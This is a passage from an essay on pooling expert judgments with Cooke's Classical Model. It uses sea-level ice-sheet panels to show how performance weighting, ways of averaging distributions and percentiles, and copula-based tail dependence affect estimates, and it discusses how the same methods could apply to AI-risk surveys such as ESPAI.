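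The shared mistakes are more worrying for the final estimate, because weighting can favour the experts who were least wrong but can't do much about an error that nearly all of them make. The scores also depend on which questions the organisers chose. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that removing one seed question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more.

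### Do good scores predict good answers?

Performance weighting has an unfair advantage over equal weighting if analysts test the weights on the same questions they used to set them. The ideal test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke split each study's seed questions. They set the weights with 80% of the questions, scored the pooled answers on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split.

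They did this for 33 studies that professional clients had commissioned between 2006 and 2015. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 26 of them. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. On average, performance weighting scored 1.44 times as high as equal weighting. The ratio had been 3.36 on the questions used to set the weights, so more than half of the apparent advantage disappeared on the other questions.

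An earlier analysis by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani covered 62 studies and tried splits of every size. Colson and Cooke report that performance weighting won in 45 of those studies. They then combined the two collections, removed overlaps and some studies that Eggstaff's team had divided into parts, and counted 54 wins in 73 studies.

This is good evidence that seed scores help predict how experts will do on similar questions. But the advantage of performance weighting comes from informativeness. On fresh questions, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones and about 75% as statistically accurate. That is a good tradeoff for many decisions, but it is less attractive for a town worried about the worst case, because a narrower distribution with somewhat poorer accuracy could understate the probability of extreme outcomes.

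The 2012 ice-sheet study was one of the seven in which performance weighting did worse than equal weighting. Performance weighting scored 0.62 on the questions used to set the weights, against 0.25 for equal weighting, but did 12% worse than equal weighting on new questions. One study with few questions is weak evidence about the method, but the organisers of an ice-sheet panel can't assume that weighting will help them.

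Other researchers had found weaker evidence for performance weighting. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem of testing the method on fresh questions, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and scored the pooled answer to the removed question. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies but not across a set of 40.

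Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, and they illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve the same weight, and their pooled probability of heads is 0.5. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the pooled probability of tails falls to 0.32. The test then scores this figure against the tail that was removed. Removing a head likewise lowers the pooled probability of heads to 0.32, so the test makes the pooled forecast look worse than it was every time.

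The coin example is convincing. The same effect should occur more weakly whenever analysts hold back part of a small set of questions, so Colson and Cooke's result may slightly understate how well performance weighting works.

Some of the disagreement was due to software. Cooke could not match six of Lin and Cheng's 28 studies to anything in the database they had used, and many of their other figures differed widely from the published ones. He also found errors in the code of a third team, led by Flandoli. At least one correction went against Cooke's side. For a study of Vesuvius, Flandoli's team had performance weighting slightly ahead of equal weighting, by 0.377 to 0.365, but with the checked code it was well behind, by 0.231 to 0.380.

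But Cooke co-wrote the main defence of his own method. Hanea and Nane list Bolger and Rowe among its critics. The title of Bolger and Rowe's 2015 paper states that only experimental evidence can show whether unequal weights are useful. O'Hagan asks for similar evidence, which the split-question tests do not provide.

### From near-term questions to a distant tail

The harder objection is that skill on seed questions may not carry over to the target questions. The tests above show only that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others from the same study. An ice-sheet panel is tested on quantities that somebody can check now, but it has to estimate the 95th percentile of sea-level rise in 2100 or 2300. Cooke and Goossens expect that whether skill carries over will stay an open question for some time. They did learn the true answers to target questions in one study of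 Dutch office rents, but those experts were forecasting only a year ahead.

Sixteen questions are too few to test an expert's tail estimates well, even in the short term. A calibrated expert would expect fewer than one of the 16 true answers to be above her 95th percentile. An expert whose stated 95th percentile is really an 85th will see the truth exceed it three times as often as she thinks, but she would still have a 28% chance of seeing no more than one answer above it. A seed test can expose someone like Farid, but it can't check a 99th percentile at all.

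Future ice loss may also depend on a process that hardly affects present measurements, in which case scores based on those measurements could favour specialists in the wrong process. For example, an expert might judge year-to-year changes in Greenland's runoff very well but have no special insight into whether ice cliffs will collapse.

Skill at one kind of judgment also may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane mention a couple of studies in which people who were better at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging the links between quantities. The ice-sheet experts had to judge how far extreme losses would occur together, but the 16 scores reflect only their percentiles. Nane and Cooke find that even the closeness of experts' medians to the truth is only weakly related to their statistical accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.25 between error size and accuracy score).

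Cooke and Goossens respond by asking whoever commissioned the study whether they would give an expert whose ranges were badly overconfident on every question they could check the same influence as one whose ranges were accurate and precise. Most people would not. The argument is strongest for the worst performers, because an expert whose ranges miss 12 of 16 answers on familiar material is unlikely to be well calibrated on a harder question about the year 2100.

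The argument is much weaker for the experts who pass. Their scores show that they are not grossly overconfident about things they can nearly observe, which is a reason to prefer their judgment to the others'. But this is only weak evidence that the true chance of exceeding their 95th percentile for 2100 is close to 5%.

### Testing people who forecast AI risk

ESPAI has no seed questions, so AI Impacts cannot tell researchers who judge probabilities well from those who are as overconfident as the worst ice-sheet experts. No one can say whether the survey's medians would rise or fall if the better judges counted for more. Cooke and Goossens advise analysts who can't find relevant seed questions to give up on rational consensus and choose another goal, such as a census of opinion. By that advice, it is reasonable to run a survey that measures what the field thinks.

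Superforecasters have passed a severe test. Colson and Cooke note that the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, started with more than 3,000 people and in effect gave 98% of them zero weight. But its questions were about current events, which are at best a neighbouring field by Hanea and Nane's standards.

LEAP's questions about AI are a better test. As the answers become known, researchers can see whether the more accurate forecasters give higher or lower estimates of catastrophic risk. If accurate AI experts and accurate superforecasters still disagreed about extinction, they would probably be disagreeing about something near-term AI questions don't cover, such as whether people could recover from a disaster.

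The choice of scoring rule also matters. Forecasts of yes-or-no events usually get a Brier score, based on the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Nane and Cooke imagine two weather forecasters who each forecast rain for 1,000 days. When the first gives a 5% chance of rain, it rains on 5% of those days, and her other probabilities match the observed frequencies just as exactly. When the second gives a 45% chance, it rains on 1% of those days, and when the second gives 55%, it rains on 99%. The second still gets the better score, 0.18 against 0.34 for the first.

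The second forecaster wins because he is much better at telling wet days from dry ones, but anyone who took his 45% literally would be wrong by a factor of 45. Someone forecasting AI could likewise have the best Brier score in a group even if her small probabilities were far too large or far too small. Such errors matter for extinction risk, where the task is to estimate the size of a small probability.

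### How many forecasts it takes to check a small probability

Suppose a group of forecasters gives each of many events a 5% chance, and a critic thinks such events happen 1% of the time. To decide between them, someone has to wait and count how many of the events happen.

With 124 independent events, the critic could be judged right if two or fewer happen. This rule would wrongly favour the critic about 5% of the time if the true rate is 5%, and correctly favour the critic 87% of the time if it is 1%. With 93 events, the best equally strict rule would correctly favour the critic only 76% of the time, below the 80% that researchers usually aim for. So it takes roughly 120 resolved forecasts to tell 1% from 5%.

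The same calculation applies to the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. It would take about 160 independent events to test whether the kinds of event that the experts rate at 3% actually happen 0.38% of the time. Adding forecasters would not help, because each event has only one outcome, however many people predict it.

AI events are also correlated. If progress suddenly speeds up, models may pass many tests in the same year, and many forecasts will be wrong together. Statisticians can estimate how many independent events would carry the same information as n correlated ones by dividing n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the typical correlation between two outcomes. With a correlation of only 0.05, 124 events carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. Organisers could reduce the problem by spreading questions over many years and subjects, but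 then they would wait longer for an answer.

Percentile questions need fewer outcomes than yes-or-no questions because each answer gives information about the expert's whole distribution. Hanea and Nane note that the yes-or-no version of the Classical Model needs many more seed questions and that analysts have seldom used it. They also want seed questions to have exactly the same format as the target questions. An AI panel can either score experts on about 16 percentile questions and hope that the skill extends to the probability of a single event, or collect hundreds of yes-or-no outcomes.

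### Seed questions for AI

A workable test could begin with percentiles and cover each kind of knowledge that an extinction estimate depends on. Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced set of questions when a problem involves several disciplines. Four invented examples show what these might look like:

| Part of the risk | Possible seed question, for an answer within a year |
|---|---|
| Capability | What percentage of a new, unpublished set of research tasks will the best AI model complete by 30 June? |
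| Control | In what percentage of test runs will outside evaluators see the next leading model act beyond its permissions? |
| Misuse | How many criminal cases involving AI-assisted fraud will prosecutors in a named country open this year? |
| Government response | How many days will pass between the next serious AI incident and the first binding order from a regulator? |

Each question would need tighter definitions, such as what counts as a serious incident. The organisers would also have to keep company employees from answering questions about results they had already seen. But none of the questions tests memory, and an expert who gives very narrow ranges on all four subjects would soon be shown to be overconfident.

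A panel could add yes-or-no questions about improbable events, such as whether a developer will withdraw a released model within 90 days for safety reasons. These would be closer in format to the extinction question. They would be useful mainly in a long series, because a handful of outcomes is too few to judge whether an expert's 2% estimates are accurate.

Such a test would take far longer than ESPAI's 15 minutes, and few of the thousands of researchers on its mailing list would agree to that for $50. AI Impacts could instead invite a few dozen respondents with widely different risk estimates to a longer exercise, pay them more, and publish their test scores next to their answers.

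## Combining many experts' answers into one estimate

Even when every expert has a test score, somebody has to choose a rule for combining the answers into one estimate, and that choice can change the result a great deal. Two teams used the same 13 experts' judgments about the ice sheets and got 95th percentiles of 84 cm and 53 cm. A researcher could honestly summarise the same five survey answers about human extinction as 3.5%, 5% or 13%.

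### Averaging distributions and averaging percentiles

Analysts who use the Classical Model first turn each expert's three percentiles into a complete distribution. Bamber and colleagues spread the probability evenly within each interval between percentiles, and out to the ends of a range that depends on the whole panel's answers, like the one used in the informativeness score. This adds as little as possible to what the expert said, but it makes the far tail of each expert's distribution depend on the other experts' answers. The oceanographer in the harbour town gave a 5% chance to a rise of more than 130 cm. If the range ends at 180 cm, her 99th percentile is 170 cm. If a colleague's higher answer extends the range to 430 cm, her 99th percentile becomes 370 cm, even though her own answers are the same.

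The analysts then average the distributions. If fᵢ(x) is the probability density that expert i gives to a rise of x, wᵢ is that expert's weight and n is the number of experts, the pooled density is:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

With equal weights, each of the n experts has a weight w of 1/n. With performance weights, each expert's w is their combined score on the seed questions divided by the sum of all the experts' scores. In both cases, the pooled probability of an event, such as water coming over the sea wall, is the weighted average of the probabilities the experts give it.

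Averaging the experts' percentiles looks like a shortcut to the same result. If Qᵢ(r) is the value that expert i gives for percentile r, the pooled percentile is:

Q(r) = [Q₁(r) + Q₂(r) + … + Qₙ(r)] / n

The two rules can give completely different answers. Suppose the town asks two more oceanographers. Hugo is sure the rise will be between 20 and 40 cm, and Ines is sure it will be between 100 and 140 cm. Each thinks all values in their own range are equally likely.

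| | Hugo | Ines | Average of distributions | Average of percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 21 cm | 102 cm | 22 cm | 61.5 cm |
| 50th percentile | 30 cm | 120 cm | anywhere from 40 to 100 cm | 75 cm |
| 95th percentile | 39 cm | 138 cm | 136 cm | 88.5 cm |
| Chance of passing the 100 cm wall | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Averaging the distributions leaves some probability on each expert's range, whereas averaging the percentiles puts all of it between 60 and 90 cm, where neither expert puts any. The council would then conclude that its wall is safe, although one of its two experts is certain that it isn't. Bamber and colleagues warn against averaging percentiles because the result can be very overconfident.

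The percentile average is sometimes more sensible. If Hugo and Ines had studied the same evidence and each had made a random error, the truth might well lie between their ranges. But then both were also far too confident, and a narrow pooled range would repeat that mistake.

### What weighting did to the ice-sheet estimate

Cooke's theory requires a cut-off for statistical accuracy but doesn't specify its value. Analysts usually choose one by trial. They start with all the experts, drop the one with the lowest statistical accuracy, pool the rest, and score the pool on the seed questions as if it were a single expert. They repeat this until one expert is left and keep the cut-off that gave the best score.

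For the 2018 panel, this procedure gave a cut-off of 0.399, which only two of the experts passed. Bamber and colleagues wanted both workshops represented, so they used a cut-off of 0.01, which eight experts passed. The combined score on the seed questions was only slightly lower for the pool of eight (0.4795) than for the pool of two (0.4914). The pool of eight also had a somewhat wider distribution, which is a reasonable trade-off for not basing a global estimate on two people.

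It still rests on them to a large extent. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a 2024 reanalysis of the panel's answers, lists the weights, shown here from largest to smallest:

| Expert number | 14 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 9 | 24 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight | 30% | 28% | 11% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 4% | 3% |

In the paper's table of weights, experts 3 and 14 together hold 58% of the weight, but the discussion gives their joint share as 52%. The table is more likely to be right, because its weights add up to exactly 100% and a figure caption repeats the values for these two experts. The paper does not explain the 52%, but expert 14 alone would have that share in a pool of just these two, so the figure may have come from a different calculation.

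These two experts disagreed by more than a third of a metre. For warming of 5 °C by 2100, expert 3's answers imply an average ice-sheet contribution to sea-level rise of 789 mm, and expert 14's imply 431 mm. The pooled average is 589 mm. It would have been about 700 mm if expert 3 had held the pair's combined 58% weight, and about 490 mm if expert 14 had. Neither expert scored much better than the other on the 16 test questions, so the scores cannot settle the disagreement.

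Bamber and colleagues checked the pool's stability by removing one expert at a time, and then one seed question at a time. The pool's scores changed very little compared with the differences among the experts. This is reassuring about the scores, but a pool's estimate for 2100 can change even when its accuracy and informativeness on the seed questions stay the same.

The 2024 reanalysis also shows how performance weighting affected the estimate. The figures below are for +5 °C in 2100. They exclude the roughly 8 cm of baseline ice loss and treat the ice-sheet processes as independent of one another, an assumption that affects the tail.

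| Contribution of the ice sheets | Mean | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 623 mm | 2 mm | 461 mm | 1,728 mm |
| Performance weights | 589 mm | 15 mm | 483 mm | 1,484 mm |

Performance weighting lowered the 95th percentile by 244 mm, or 14%, and raised the median slightly. A planner who uses the median could work from either row, but one who builds for the 95th percentile would build almost a quarter of a metre lower with performance weights. The paper says that the equally weighted pool covers "all experts", which could mean the whole panel or only the eight with nonzero weight. If it means the eight, the table does not show the effect of dropping the other experts.

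Weighting mattered far more in a smaller trial the organisers had run beforehand. Nine experts estimated the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 with 3 °C of warming, and the optimal cut-off kept two of them. The mean fell from 615 mm with equal weights to 335 mm with performance weights, and the 95th percentile fell from 1,120 to 719 mm. The organisers concluded that the choice of weights affected the estimate more than anything else they varied.

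The briefing note sent to the 2018 experts before the workshops included these results. Every panel member could have seen an earlier pooled estimate, and read that the statistically accurate experts had given lower numbers, before answering. People tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen, so illustrating the method with an unrelated subject would have been safer.

### The dispute over the 2012 panel

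De Vries and van de Wal objected to how Bamber and Aspinall pooled the experts' 2012 answers. They argued that the experts disagreed widely about the upper limits, especially for Antarctica, and that a weighted average hides this disagreement. For both Antarctic ice sheets, the pooled 95th percentile was near the top of the individual answers because a few experts with very high estimates had also earned high weights. They wrote that "we do not know" is not far from the truth when experts differ this much.

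De Vries and van de Wal also found that the published 95th percentile, 84 cm of total rise from 2010 to 2100, depended on a lowest possible value that no expert had supplied. The experts had estimated how fast each ice sheet would be raising the sea in 2100, and the analysts had to turn three percentiles into a full distribution before they could add the sheets' contributions. They used a log-normal curve, which has a long upper tail and needs a lowest possible value. De Vries and van de Wal tried different lowest values with the same pooled percentiles. A curve that fitted all three percentiles exactly gave a 95th percentile of 117 cm, while setting the lowest value to −3 mm a year for each ice sheet gave 70 cm.

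Their alternative treated all the experts as equal. For each ice sheet, they fitted one curve to the experts' 5th percentiles, another to the medians and a third to the 95th percentiles, with each curve running from the lowest answer to the highest. They drew one value at random from each curve, built a distribution from the three values, and added the distributions for the ice sheets together. Repeating this 10,000 times gave a range of possible answers for every percentile of the total. For the 95th percentile, the median result was 53 cm, and half of the results fell between 38 and 77 cm. Removing the highest and lowest expert answers changed that median to 52 cm. Their central estimate for the total rise was 35 cm, higher than Bamber and Aspinall's 29 cm, so their method did not lower every estimate.

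In their 2016 reply, Bamber and colleagues called this an unorthodox way of averaging percentiles. They showed that averaging percentiles is the same as taking a harmonic mean of the experts' densities, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Where an expert's probability is thinly spread, a small step in percentile covers a large step in sea level, so the slope of the percentile curve is one divided by the density. Averaging the curves averages those slopes. In the harbour example, Hugo's density is 1/20 per centimetre and Ines's is 1/40, so the average of their percentiles has a density of 1/30. The harmonic mean is pulled towards the smallest number, so for 0.01 and 0.99 it is about 0.02.

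The average of the experts' percentiles would fail a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level on the seed questions of 18 out of 33 professional studies, and at the 0.1% level in nine. A well-calibrated pool would fail the 5% test in about two. This is strong evidence against treating averaged percentiles as the percentiles of a single good forecaster.

This evidence is weaker against de Vries and van de Wal, because they reported the median and spread of their results instead of an average. The reply argues that their curves, if fitted by least squares, would return the plain average of the experts' answers. But that would require the best fit to be a flat line, which happens only when all the answers are equal. A curve that rises from the lowest answer to the highest keeps the spread between experts.

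The objection is still mostly right. The 53 cm figure is roughly a typical expert's 95th percentile, and the range of 38 to 77 cm shows how much the experts differ about it. Neither is an estimate of the level that the sea has a 5% chance of passing. An expert who fears a collapse of West Antarctica raises the estimated chance of an extreme rise when analysts average the experts' distributions, but has little effect on the median of their percentiles. The 84 cm figure is therefore the right kind of estimate for designing a sea wall.

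It is less clear whether this is the right number. Bamber and colleagues replied that their software had fitted the curves without anyone choosing a lowest value, and they accepted that other curves were possible. Their reply does not answer the finding that reasonable choices give anything from 70 to 117 cm. They also complained, fairly, that de Vries and van de Wal never defined the "level of consensus" they wanted to preserve. A planner could still use both results, one as an estimate of the tail and the other as a warning about how much the experts disagree on it.

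### How ESPAI pools its dates

AI Impacts faces the same choice in its questions about when machines will be able to do something. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability. A gamma distribution is a lopsided curve with two adjustable numbers, often used for waiting times. The researchers then average all the curves with equal weights.

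ESPAI uses the first of the two rules above, averaging the respondents' distributions, so a minority who expect high-level machine intelligence to take centuries still influence the late end of the curve. Its 2023 estimate of 2047 is the year when the average of the respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, not the date the median respondent gave. The analysts kept people who wrote "never" in the pool by entering their answer as 100 million years, and the exact figure made no difference to the results.

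A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, so the fitted curve may differ from the respondent's answers. Bamber and colleagues give this as a reason for not fitting a normal distribution to their experts' percentiles. The effect on ESPAI's 50% date is probably modest, but the ends of the curve call for more caution because they depend more on the shape of the gamma distribution.

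The pooled date is also a compromise between two ways of asking the question. The 50% point was 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. Pooling the two groups puts it 24 years away, in 2047, but that date would have been different if AI Impacts had given one format to more people.

The uncertainty band around the pooled curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of respondents, which made the estimate of the average more precise, and not to closer agreement among the researchers.

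### Three ways to pool a single probability

Respondents answer ESPAI's extinction questions with a single number, so there are no curves to combine. Grace and colleagues report the median, the mean and the share of respondents who gave at least 10%. For the general question in 2023, the mean was about three times the median, so two accurate news reports could give very different figures.

Forecasters sometimes use a further summary, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 5% is odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. To pool n answers p₁ to pₙ, an analyst turns each into odds, multiplies them together, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

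o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

pooled probability = o / (1 + o)

If five researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, their mean is 13.2% and their median is 5%. The geometric mean of their odds (about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.1111 and 1) is 0.0358, which is a probability of 3.5%. The table also shows what happens when the lowest or highest answer becomes more extreme.

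| Summary | The five answers | Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | Highest answer rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

If you picked one of the five researchers at random and believed their answer, your overall probability of extinction would be the mean. The mean is also the closest match to the ice-sheet method, because averaging distributions for an event that either happens or doesn't is the same as averaging the probabilities. A government that considers the five equally credible has good reason to use it. But 10 of the 13.2 percentage points come from the researcher who said 50%. If seed questions showed that this person was badly overconfident and their weight was reduced to zero, the mean would fall to 4%. ESPAI has no seed-question scores, so nobody knows which of its high answers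 deserve their influence on the mean.

The median shows what the middle of the profession thinks. Careless or extreme answers barely change it, which is useful in a short online survey. For the same reason, it doesn't show how worried the more worried half of respondents are. The median of the five answers would still be 5% if the two highest were both 99%.

The geometric mean of odds suits a group whose members are all making rough estimates from the same evidence. It treats a step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as a step from 1% to 10%. If a new finding doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds also double, which is not generally true of the mean. Its weakness is that tiny probabilities affect it strongly. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled result 0%, whatever the other answers are, and an analyst who replaces the zeros with some small number is in effect choosing the result. People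 are also especially unreliable at distinguishing between tiny probabilities, as the college graduates' answers in the "1 in X" format suggest.

ESPAI's share of respondents who answered 10% or higher avoids some of these problems because it measures how common a level of worry is, not the probability of extinction. Grace and colleagues also plot 800 respondents' individual answers to the question about long-run outcomes. This plot shows the range of opinion, from very hopeful to very gloomy, better than any of the summaries.

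### When one number hides two camps

Pooling loses the most information when experts fall into groups with different views of the world. If 51 of 100 researchers put the risk of extinction at 1% and the other 49 put it at 40%, the median is 1%. If two researchers then switch from 1% to 40%, the median becomes 40%. The mean stays near 20% and the geometric mean of odds stays between 7% and 8% when converted to a probability, but none of the researchers believes either figure.

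A mean of 20% may be the right number for some decisions, such as how much to spend on a precaution that works equally well whichever camp is right. It is a poor guide when the two camps would choose different policies. The camp with the lower estimate might want ordinary safety rules and the camp with the higher one a halt to development, and a policy designed for a 20% risk might be unsuitable under either estimate.

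Bamber and colleagues wrote in their 2016 reply that if experts split into schools of thought whose ranges do not overlap, the organisers should normally go back to them before pooling their answers, because the question may be ambiguous or the experts may know different things. They saw no such split in the 2012 panel. An ice-sheet team can go back to its experts in an afternoon because everyone is in the same building. ESPAI's organisers would need follow-up interviews, but even a dozen with people who answered below 1% and above 30% might show whether they disagree about AI or about what "disempowerment" means.

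Letting experts revise their answers does not always bring them closer together. Few of the 2018 ice-sheet experts changed an answer after discussion, and the eight whose answers were given weight still disagreed widely about the upper tail. In the 2024 reanalysis, expert 8's answers for +5 °C imply a 95th percentile just below 1 metre, and expert 12's imply 2.1 metres. Both had passed the same test of statistical accuracy.

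Lasting disagreement of this kind is not a failure of the procedure. If everybody had moved towards the provisional average, the final range would have been narrower even though nobody had learned more about ice. But the disagreement makes the pooled 95th percentile depend on how each view is weighted, and readers can judge this effect only if the organisers publish the individual answers beside the pooled result.

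The gap is much wider for AI. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Pooling the two medians as if each were a single answer gives 1.7% with the mean and 1.1% with the geometric mean of odds. Either figure would be too low by a factor of about two or three if the experts are right, and too high by a factor of three or more if the superforecasters are.

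## Modelling how risks combine in the tail

A pooled distribution covers one quantity at a time, but a coastal planner needs the total from all three ice sheets. The worst totals depend on whether the sheets tend to lose a lot of ice together, and in 2018 the organisers asked their experts about this directly. Researchers who model an AI catastrophe as a series of steps face a similar problem, and most of their models treat the steps as unrelated.

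### Why percentiles cannot be added

Adding the averages of separate risks gives the average of their total, but adding their percentiles usually doesn't give the same percentile of the total. The table gives Bamber and colleagues' figures for 2300 at +5 °C, in centimetres, excluding the ice loss already under way around 2000.

| Contribution to sea level by 2300 | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
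| East Antarctica | 63 | 498 |
| West Antarctica | 111 | 378 |
| Greenland | 113 | 332 |
| Sum of the three rows above | 287 | 1,208 |
| Total if the sheets are independent | 287 | 823 |
| Total with the links the experts described | 287 | 966 |

The figure of 1,208 cm would be right only if the sheets were perfectly dependent, so that whenever one passed its 95th percentile, the other two did as well. The probability of all three doing so would then be 0.05. If the sheets are independent, that probability is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or one in 8,000. The total could also exceed 1,208 cm if a single sheet went far beyond its 95th percentile, so a total that high is somewhat more likely than one in 8,000. It is still less likely than 5%, because the 95th percentile of the total is 823 cm if the sheets are independent.

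Adding the percentiles gives a total 2.4 metres above the panel's own estimate, and assuming independence gives one 1.4 metres below it.

Weak correlations matter more when the total has many parts. If n quantities are equally uncertain and every pair has correlation ρ, the spread of their sum is √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times what it would be if they were independent. The briefing note for the 2018 experts used 500 quantities with a correlation of 0.2. The formula gives √100.8, or about 10, so an analyst who ignored the correlation would report a range about a tenth as wide as it should be. A correlation of 0.2 between two glaciers is so weak that a specialist who studies only one of them might never notice it.

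### What the organisers asked about dependence

Tail dependence is the tendency of two quantities to take extreme values together. An ordinary correlation can miss it because it describes how the quantities move together on average. The briefing note gives the example of Jakobshavn and Petermann, two Greenland glaciers 1,274 km apart. In normal conditions, each may respond mostly to its local weather. But a very large ice loss at Jakobshavn would be a sign of widespread warming, which could also reach Petermann.

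For each chosen pair of processes, the organisers asked experts how likely one process was to exceed its median if the other exceeded its median, and how likely it was to exceed its own 95th percentile if the other did the same. In the 1990s, studies of nuclear accidents had asked only about the median. For the 2012 ice-sheet study, the analysts had set the links between processes themselves, using simple assumptions.

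Experts could answer in numbers or in words. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, the 2024 reanalysis by Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, translated the answers with a fixed scale. Part of it looks like this:

| Description | Chance that the second exceeds its median | Chance that the second exceeds its 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Strong positive | 80% | 80% |
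| Positive | 70% | 50% |
| Weak positive | 60% | 30% |
| Independent | 50% | 5% |
| Weak negative | 40% | 3% |

If the tail link between two processes is "positive", both exceed their 95th percentiles with probability 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is ten times the 0.25% for independent processes. But the scale also chooses the numbers for the experts. An expert who thought of a tail link as "weak positive" was assigned a 30% chance that one process exceeds its 95th percentile if the other does. That is six times the value for independent processes, and the expert might have hesitated to write it down.

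Three processes on each of three ice sheets make 36 possible pairs. The analysts cut these to about a dozen, keeping the pairs within each sheet and, between sheets, only those for the flow of solid ice into the sea. They asked about only one case, 2100 at +5 °C, and applied the answers to every other date and to the +2 °C path. The 966 cm figure for 2300 therefore depends on the assumption that the sheets will be linked in the 23rd century as they are in the 21st. If a collapse in West Antarctica takes two centuries to affect its neighbour, the links could be stronger by then. At +2 °C they could be weaker, because fewer of the shared causes of extreme loss might occur.

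Bamber and colleagues say that many scientists are unfamiliar with dependence, particularly tail dependence, and they gave the experts a presentation on it beforehand. Some answers were still hard to reconcile. One expert said that runoff and snowfall in Greenland were unrelated overall but strongly linked in the extremes, and that both were strongly linked to ice flow throughout. The analysts could not find a model that matched all of these judgements. They aimed for a 70% tail link between runoff and ice flow and got 47%. The seed questions had not tested the experts' ability to judge dependence.

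### Copulas

To calculate a total, analysts need the probability of every combination of values. A copula lets them keep each expert's percentiles and specify separately how the quantities depend on each other. They first replace each value with its rank in its own distribution, so a median becomes 0.5 and a 95th percentile becomes 0.95. Each quantity is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever its units or the shape of its original distribution. A copula is a joint distribution of these ranks.

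For two quantities, C(u, v) is the probability that the first has a rank below u and the second a rank below v. If they are independent, C(u, v) = uv. An expert's answer about a threshold p fixes one value of the copula through this formula:

chance that the second exceeds p, given that the first does = (1 − 2p + C(p, p)) / (1 − p)

If p = 0.95 and the risks are independent, C(0.95, 0.95) is 0.9025 and the formula gives 5%, as it should. An answer of 50% requires C(0.95, 0.95) to be 0.925.

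The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which uses the pattern of links between variables that follow bell curves. It needs only one number, the correlation, for each pair of variables, and some popular spreadsheet tools for risk analysis offer no other copula. Its weakness is in the tail. The table compares it with a Gumbel copula, with both set to give the same link at the median. The last row follows from the formulas for the two copulas.

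| Threshold that the first quantity exceeds | Chance that the second does too, Gaussian (correlation 0.6) | Same chance, Gumbel (parameter 1.65) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 70% | 70% |
| 95th percentile | 31% | 50% |
| 99.9th percentile | 9% | 48% |

An analyst who looked only at the middle of the data could not tell the Gaussian and Gumbel copulas apart. They differ in the chance that one variable exceeds a high threshold given that the other does. As the threshold rises, this chance levels off near 48% under the Gumbel copula, but under the Gaussian copula it keeps falling towards zero unless the correlation is perfect. This fall to zero is called "no tail dependence", and it means the Gaussian copula in effect assumes that the most extreme events happen separately.

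In the 2024 reanalysis, the analysts used each expert's two answers about a pair of processes to choose a copula for that pair. They used a Gumbel or Gaussian copula for moderate links, and a survival Clayton copula for links that were strong both in the middle of the distribution and in the tail. If the expert saw no link in the tail, the analysts used a Frank copula, which has no tail dependence. They used a t-copula for processes that were unrelated in normal conditions but extreme together. They then joined the pairs into one network per expert, calculated that expert's distribution for the total, and averaged these distributions using the performance weights.

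Runoff and ice flow both raise sea level, so a positive link between them lengthens the upper tail of the total. Snowfall on the ice sheet lowers sea level, so a positive link between snowfall and ice flow makes the total less extreme, because if warm conditions bring heavy snow to Antarctica at the same time as fast ice flow, the two partly cancel.

### How much dependence changed the ice-sheet estimate

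For 2100 at +5 °C, dependence left the panel's mean at about 59 cm, lowered the median from 48 to 44 cm, and raised the 95th percentile from 148 to 165 cm, or 11%. These figures again exclude the baseline loss. Dependence moved probability from the middle towards both ends, so a planner who looked only at the mean would see no effect. Performance weighting had lowered the 95th percentile by 24 cm, and dependence added back 17 cm. Bamber and colleagues report a similar increase, roughly 15%, for the published study.

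In the organisers' trial before the workshops, the 95th percentile for 3 °C of warming was 719 mm with no links. Including the answers about medians raised it to 749 mm, and adding the answers about 95th percentiles raised it to 785 mm. Just over half of the increase would have been missed if the organisers had asked only about medians, as the nuclear studies did.

The effect of dependence looks larger at a fixed height. The 2024 reanalysis reports that, at +5 °C, including dependence raises the chance of the ice sheets adding more than 2 metres to sea level by 2100 from 1% to 4.8%. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's 95th percentile of 165 cm and 99th percentile of about 260 cm. If the chance of exceeding 165 cm is 5%, the chance of exceeding 200 cm should be noticeably lower, and a smooth curve between the two percentiles gives about 3%. The 2019 study's 95th percentile,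 170 cm without the baseline, also supports the lower number. Dependence probably tripled the chance of more than 2 metres, which is still a large change for a town deciding whether to plan for that much rise.

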